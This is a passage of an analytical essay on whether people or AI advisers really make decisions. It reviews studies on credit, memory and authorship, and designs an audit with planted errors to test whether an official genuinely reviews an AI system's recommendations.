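Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, studied 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore to test whether the public sees things this way. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after only skimming it. In different versions of the story, Robin writes the post by hand, with an ordinary language model, or with a model trained further on Robin's own past writing, and the post turns out to be either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated the credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

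Robin lost 19 points of credit for using the ordinary model in the UK, 25 in the US and 12 in China, but lost no measurable credit for using the personalised model in any of the three. Blame did not fall measurably in any of these countries, and in the UK it rose by 11 points with the ordinary model and 13 with the personalised one. In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with handwriting.

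The results support the asymmetry and suggest that credit depends on more than the choice at hand. Robin typed short prompts and skimmed the result in both AI versions, so Robin presumably got more credit with the personalised model because of Robin's earlier writing, or because that writing is evidence that Robin could have written the post. Unaided ability turned out to be a poor test of who made a choice, but it may matter more for credit.

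People also give an AI less credit than a colleague for the same contribution. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit*, surveyed 155 knowledge workers at a large technology company. About half imagined writing something with an AI, and the rest with a colleague. They rated their partner's share of the authorship on a scale from −3 (the respondent was the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to 3 (the partner was the sole author).

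| What the partner did | Colleague | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.15 | −2.74 |
| Added new ideas | −0.79 | −1.03 |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.16 | −0.67 |
| Wrote all of it | 2.70 | 2.05 |
| Wrote a complete text without being asked | 2.04 | 2.48 |

The differences were statistically significant except those for new ideas and for unrequested text. An AI that wrote a complete text without being asked got more credit than one that wrote it on request, which scored 1.85. Some respondents explained that the person who asks has started the work. One respondent judged authorship by who started the work, who determined the main concepts, what tools they used and who decided the final form, which is close to dividing authorship by stages.

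These findings are compatible with those of Earp and colleagues. Robin lost some credit for using an ordinary language model, and the survey suggests that Robin would have lost more for getting the same help from a colleague. The survey is limited as evidence about decisions, since it concerned writing, the respondents all worked for one company, and they may have favoured themselves because they were imagining their own work. It also can't show whether the AI deserved less credit or people were reluctant to credit a machine.

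Blame may shift in a similar way, though only slightly. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice to act selfishly or generously. They assigned about two points more responsibility to human advisers than to AI advisers, but they were no more lenient in punishing people who had followed a human's advice than those who had followed an AI's.

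Official authority needs a third test. An office-holder can exercise her power lawfully without showing talent or effort, and even when she exercises it badly. If the law gives the flood budget to the official, the test is whether she considered the plans and reached her own conclusion. A deputy whom nobody authorised can't make the decision for her, even if he deserves all the credit for the plan. Authority is therefore closer to authorship than credit or blame is, but it also requires the author to be the person the law names.

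Using three tests could let an employer attribute a decision to the official when it goes wrong and to the system when it goes well, and justify this by citing the difference between credit and blame. This would be unfair to the official whose file arrived five seconds before the deadline, because she had no reasonable chance to find the fault. Whoever set that deadline is largely to blame for her approval.

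## Auditing real decisions

A town that wants to know whether its official, rather than the AI system advising her, decides applications for flood doors can ask her, read the records or test her. Her own account afterwards is the weakest evidence. Logs and transcripts are better, and a note of her view written before she saw the system's advice is better still. The best evidence comes from tests in which an auditor controls the advice, because they show what she does when it is missing or wrong.

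### What people say afterwards

People often forget which ideas were theirs. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the sea. They used a chatbot for half of the problems and worked alone on the others. Then they wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again using the chatbot for half. About a week later they reread the sentences, along with 20 they had never seen, and said where each idea and each sentence had come from. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer:

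| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |

When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, people did worse than chance at identifying whose idea it was, because they usually claimed it as their own. An official who writes her own memo in favour of the basin the system proposed is in much the same position.

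Asking people how sure they are doesn't help. In that last group, average confidence was 80 out of 100, and people were not measurably more confident when they were right. Many said they had used the style of a sentence as a clue, so they were partly working out the answer rather than remembering it. The official's decisions about flood doors probably blur together as the 40 ideas in the online experiment did, although she would surely remember a week spent on the flood plans better than participants remembered any one idea.

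Asking her at the moment of decision would avoid lapses of memory, but the feeling of having done something can also mislead. In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published an experiment in which 51 students each shared a computer mouse with a stranger. Each pair moved a cursor over a picture of small toys and stopped it about every 30 seconds, then separately rated how far they had intended the stop. The stranger was secretly working for the experimenters and forced four of the stops, each on a particular toy. The student heard the toy's name, such as "swan", through headphones at about the same time.

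On average, the students rated the forced stops as 52 per cent intended, slightly less than the 56 per cent for stops the stranger had left to them. They reported more intention when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or a second after. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people feel they have willed an act when a matching thought comes just before it. A recommendation that appears on the official's screen a few seconds before she approves it has the same timing.

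On a more modest reading of the experiment, the students may have correctly felt that they were taking part in a joint movement, since their hands were on the mouse too. They also could not report that the stranger had made the stop, because the lowest rating on the scale meant that they had allowed it to happen.

People may also know what an AI contributed and leave it out. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people produce postcards in four ways: writing the text themselves, editing an AI's text, choosing among several AI texts, and accepting a single AI text unchanged. Participants then filled in a form to publish each card, with a blank line for the author. For each kind of AI text, six or seven of the 30 named the AI, although participants mostly judged that the text should belong to it.

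In a second experiment, 96 people received postcards supposedly written for them by an AI or by a person called Sasha, and picked the author from a list. This time 25 people left out the AI and 17 left out Sasha. Far more people credited the AI than in the first experiment, perhaps because the list reminded them that they could. An employer that wants staff to report an AI's contribution should therefore ask about it directly. Even so, feeling that the text belonged to the AI correlated only weakly (0.24) with naming the AI as an author.

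Interviews are still a good way to learn about working conditions. The former Cigna doctor's remark about clicking and submitting was persuasive partly because it reflected badly on the doctor. An official who says she had four minutes per file is more credible than one who says she considered every file carefully.

### What logs show and miss

A log can preserve what people forget or leave out. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built a writing editor and had 176 people use it to write an email alone, and a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions of up to one sentence. The editor recorded each request for a suggestion, whether the person accepted or ignored the suggestion, and what they edited and when. From these records, Zhang and colleagues estimated that 28 to 30 per cent of the words in the assisted texts came from the AI. The finished documents did not show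 which words these were, because suggestions appeared in grey but turned black once the person accepted them.

Researchers could also use the log to compare people's sense of ownership with the AI's share of the words. Half of the participants received suggestions adapted to a sample of their own writing. They felt more ownership of the result than the other half did, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, even though the AI's share of the words was about five percentage points higher.

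The AI's share of the words is a poor measure of its share of a decision. If the system drafts a 300-word letter granting a family its flood doors, and the official changes "approve" to "refuse", she has reversed the outcome by changing one word.

In a log, an idea also counts as hers if she reads it and types it in her own words, or gets it from a chatbot on her phone. Zindulka and colleagues recorded when participants left the experiment's window, which can show that someone looked elsewhere but not what they looked at. A list of clicks also doesn't include her reasons.

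Logs are better at ruling out a proper review than at confirming one. If an official approved an application four seconds after it arrived, without opening the file, she didn't consider it. If the file was open for twenty minutes, she may have read it or been doing something else. Even to rule out a proper review, a log has to keep the system's original proposal, the options she rejected and the time of each step, because the final letter and the approval alone show little more than a signature would.

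### Classifying conversations

Transcripts reveal more than clicks do because they include what a person asked for and how she responded. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used them to study whether people keep their own judgment when they talk to a chatbot. Their sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked.

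One version of Claude screened out conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger version then rated the rest on three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand moral judgments to the AI, or hand over decisions and actions that depend on personal values. The last risk is closest to authorship. On that risk, a conversation rated "none" if the AI helped someone clarify her goals while she stayed in charge, "mild" if she asked for direction on minor matters but kept her authority, "moderate" if she regularly handed over some significant decisions, and "severe" if she handed over many decisions in different parts of her life.

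Anthropic published a summary with these approximate rates:

| What the AI might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Moral judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

An organisation can't assume these rates apply to its own staff, because they depend heavily on the subject of the conversation. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

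Users mostly brought this about themselves by asking what to do or write and then accepting the answer. They also seemed to like it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received approving ratings more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values. A staff satisfaction survey about an AI system would therefore be poor evidence of who is deciding.

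The ratings measure the potential for distortion, since the classifier was given one conversation, with no record of what the user thought beforehand or did afterwards. Someone who replied "perfect" to a draft message may have later sent something else. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their values in only 0.018 per cent of conversations, though they think this is an underestimate because few people return to a chatbot to report regret.

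The classifier's accuracy is also hard to judge. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

An employer could use a similar classifier to find conversations worth reading, but not to count the decisions that staff handed over to the AI. Suppose staff hand over the decision in 100 of 10,000 conversations, and the classifier catches 90 of these but also flags 2 per cent of the rest. It then flags 198 conversations by mistake, so fewer than a third of the flagged conversations are real cases.

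### One protocol for 1,000 decisions

Suppose an auditor follows the official through her next 1,000 applications for flood doors. Before the system shows its recommendation, she enters yes or no and the fact that matters most to her. In 100 randomly chosen cases, the system then gives no recommendation. The auditor also plants 20 wrong recommendations and 20 that specialists have confirmed are right. That leaves 860 ordinary applications with advice. In 50 of these, just before her decision becomes final, she answers two questions without the AI's help, one about a change to the facts that should reverse her decision and one about a change that should not.

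| Part of the protocol | Applications | What the auditor counts |
|---|---|---|
| First view before any advice | 1,000 | Answers she changes after seeing the advice |
| Advice withheld at random | 100 | Answers she changes without any advice |
| Planted errors | 20 | Rejections (3 or more to pass) |
| Recommendations confirmed as right | 20 | Rejections (3 or fewer to pass) |
| Changed-fact questions | 50 | Cases where both answers are right |

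The planted errors reveal whether she notices when the system is wrong, which her override rate can't do. If she catches each error with probability p, the chance that she catches exactly k of the 20 is:

P(k) = C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors from 20, which is 1 for no errors, 20 for one and 190 for two. The table compares two reviewers from an earlier example, one who picks a few recommendations to reject at random and so catches 2 per cent of errors, and a careful one who catches 40 per cent:

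| Planted errors caught | Reviewer who catches 2% | Reviewer who catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 27.2% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 0.31% |
| 3 or more (pass) | 0.7% | 99.6% |

The first reviewer passes less than 1 per cent of the time, and the careful one fails less than 1 per cent of the time. If an auditor initially considers the two kinds of reviewer equally likely, a pass raises the odds to about 140 to 1 in favour of the careful one.

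Real reviewers also fall in between. A reviewer who catches 10 per cent of errors passes about 32 per cent of the time, and one who catches 20 per cent passes about 79 per cent. The check is also too small to rank good reviewers. If the official catches 8 of the 20 errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 19 to 64 per cent. The calculation assumes that the errors are equally hard to spot and that finding one doesn't make her more alert to the next.

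The first views show how often the advice changed her mind. Suppose her first view matches the system's advice in 700 of the 860 ordinary cases. In the other 160, she keeps her own answer 60 times and switches 100 times, so she changes 11.6 per cent of her 860 answers after seeing the advice. If she changes only 2 of the 100 answers for which she gets no advice, the advice probably caused most of the switches.

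Recording first views also makes the trial more precise. Comparing only her final answers with and without advice would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, larger than the effect of the advice in the Wisconsin bail trial. Comparing how often she changes her mind reduces the margin to about 3.5 points.

The switches are the decisions most likely to involve deference, so the auditor should ask about them more often. Suppose she examines 25 of the 100 switches and 25 of the other 760 decisions. Someone who guesses gets both answers right a quarter of the time. If everyone who understands a case gets both right and everyone else guesses, the share of cases she understands is:

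Share understood = (share with both answers right − 0.25) / 0.75

If the official gets both right in 10 of the 25 switches, she understood about 20 per cent of the switches. If she gets both right in 22 of the other 25 decisions, she understood about 84 per cent of the other decisions. Across all 860 decisions, she therefore understood roughly 20 switches and 638 others, or 77 per cent. With so few questions, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. The 77 per cent may also include some switches in which she understood the reasons but still deferred.

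Writing down a first view may make her more careful than usual. Unless the town plans to require first views permanently, the auditor could ask for them in 200 randomly chosen cases and plant the errors in the others.

### How people could game it

An official can reject recommendations just to look independent. If she decides each one by coin toss, she is almost certain to catch three planted errors, but she will also reject about 10 of the 20 correct recommendations. She would stay within the limit of three wrong rejections only about once in 800 audits.

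She does better if she rejects 15 per cent of recommendations at random, which lets her pass both checks about 39 per cent of the time. But she will then have overridden about 130 ordinary recommendations, and specialists who review a sample of these should find that she was no better than chance at identifying which recommendations were wrong.

She could also have an AI write her reasons, and she might later believe she had thought of them herself. Asking for a single fact before the advice arrives leaves less for an AI to write. The changed-fact questions help more, if she answers them on the spot without her phone. But if she notices that changing her answer tends to lead to more questions, she may stop changing it even when the system has persuaded her.

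Entering a first view can also become a formality. An official in a hurry might enter "yes" every time and wait for the recommendation. The cases with no recommendation discourage this, because she doesn't know in advance which they are and has to decide them without help. The auditor can also check whether her first views fit the facts better than a constant "yes" would.

A harder problem arises if the official runs each file through a second AI that catches the planted errors. This may benefit the applicants, but her passing the test is then no evidence that she reviewed anything. The changed-fact questions or a log of the other programs she uses may reveal that she relied on the second AI.

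Managers also have reasons to game the audit. They could plant only obvious errors, tell staff which week to expect them, or halve the workload until the audit is over. Someone who doesn't report to the managers should therefore choose the errors and the dates.

An employer could also cite a test of the AI rather than of its staff. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) put 3,000 simulated requests to AI assistants and scored how far the replies supported human agency. In some of these, a user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, and the assistant scores well if it leaves the decision to the user. Buying the highest-scoring assistant would not show that a firm's staff make their own decisions, because a reviewer can rubber-stamp advice from any assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues also discourage treating the results as a score to maximise.

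### What it costs

The audit mainly requires staff time. Suppose writing a first view takes three minutes, deciding without advice takes an extra ten minutes, preparing and reviewing each of the 40 test recommendations takes 25 minutes, and each set of changed-fact questions takes ten minutes. The total is about 92 hours, or five and a half minutes per application. That seems reasonable for decisions about someone's home or job, but not for choosing which support ticket to answer first.

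At several hundred applications a year, the official would need two years or more to reach 1,000, and her habits and the system could both change in that time. A larger office would finish sooner by pooling its reviewers' decisions, but an average over ten people could hide one who approves everything without reading it.

Withholding good advice can also harm applicants. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time and the official 80 per cent, as in an earlier example, deciding 100 applications without advice would produce about 15 more mistakes than following the system. The town can avoid most of these extra mistakes by recording the official's answer for the audit, then revealing the recommendation and having a colleague settle any disagreement before anyone writes to the family. The colleague should also catch any planted error that the official misses.

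### From a practice to a single decision

Suppose a family asks who refused its application in March. If the audit estimates that the official made 77 per cent of her decisions herself, the family's refusal may be among the other 23 per cent. Even an official who considers nearly every file may have signed that one without reading it.

The file itself may contain better evidence. If she wrote "no, the house is above the flood line" before the recommendation appeared, and her final answer was the same, she very probably made the decision. If she wrote "yes" and changed it to "no" three seconds after the system recommended refusal, she probably deferred. The family can't learn which of these happened from the planted errors, because those measure how she handles other files.

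The audit is even weaker evidence about plan B, which she chose only once. She might approve flood doors in seconds and still give a 10-million-dollar plan a week of thought. Or she might judge doors carefully, because she knows the houses, and defer to the system on the basin because she doesn't understand the hydraulics.
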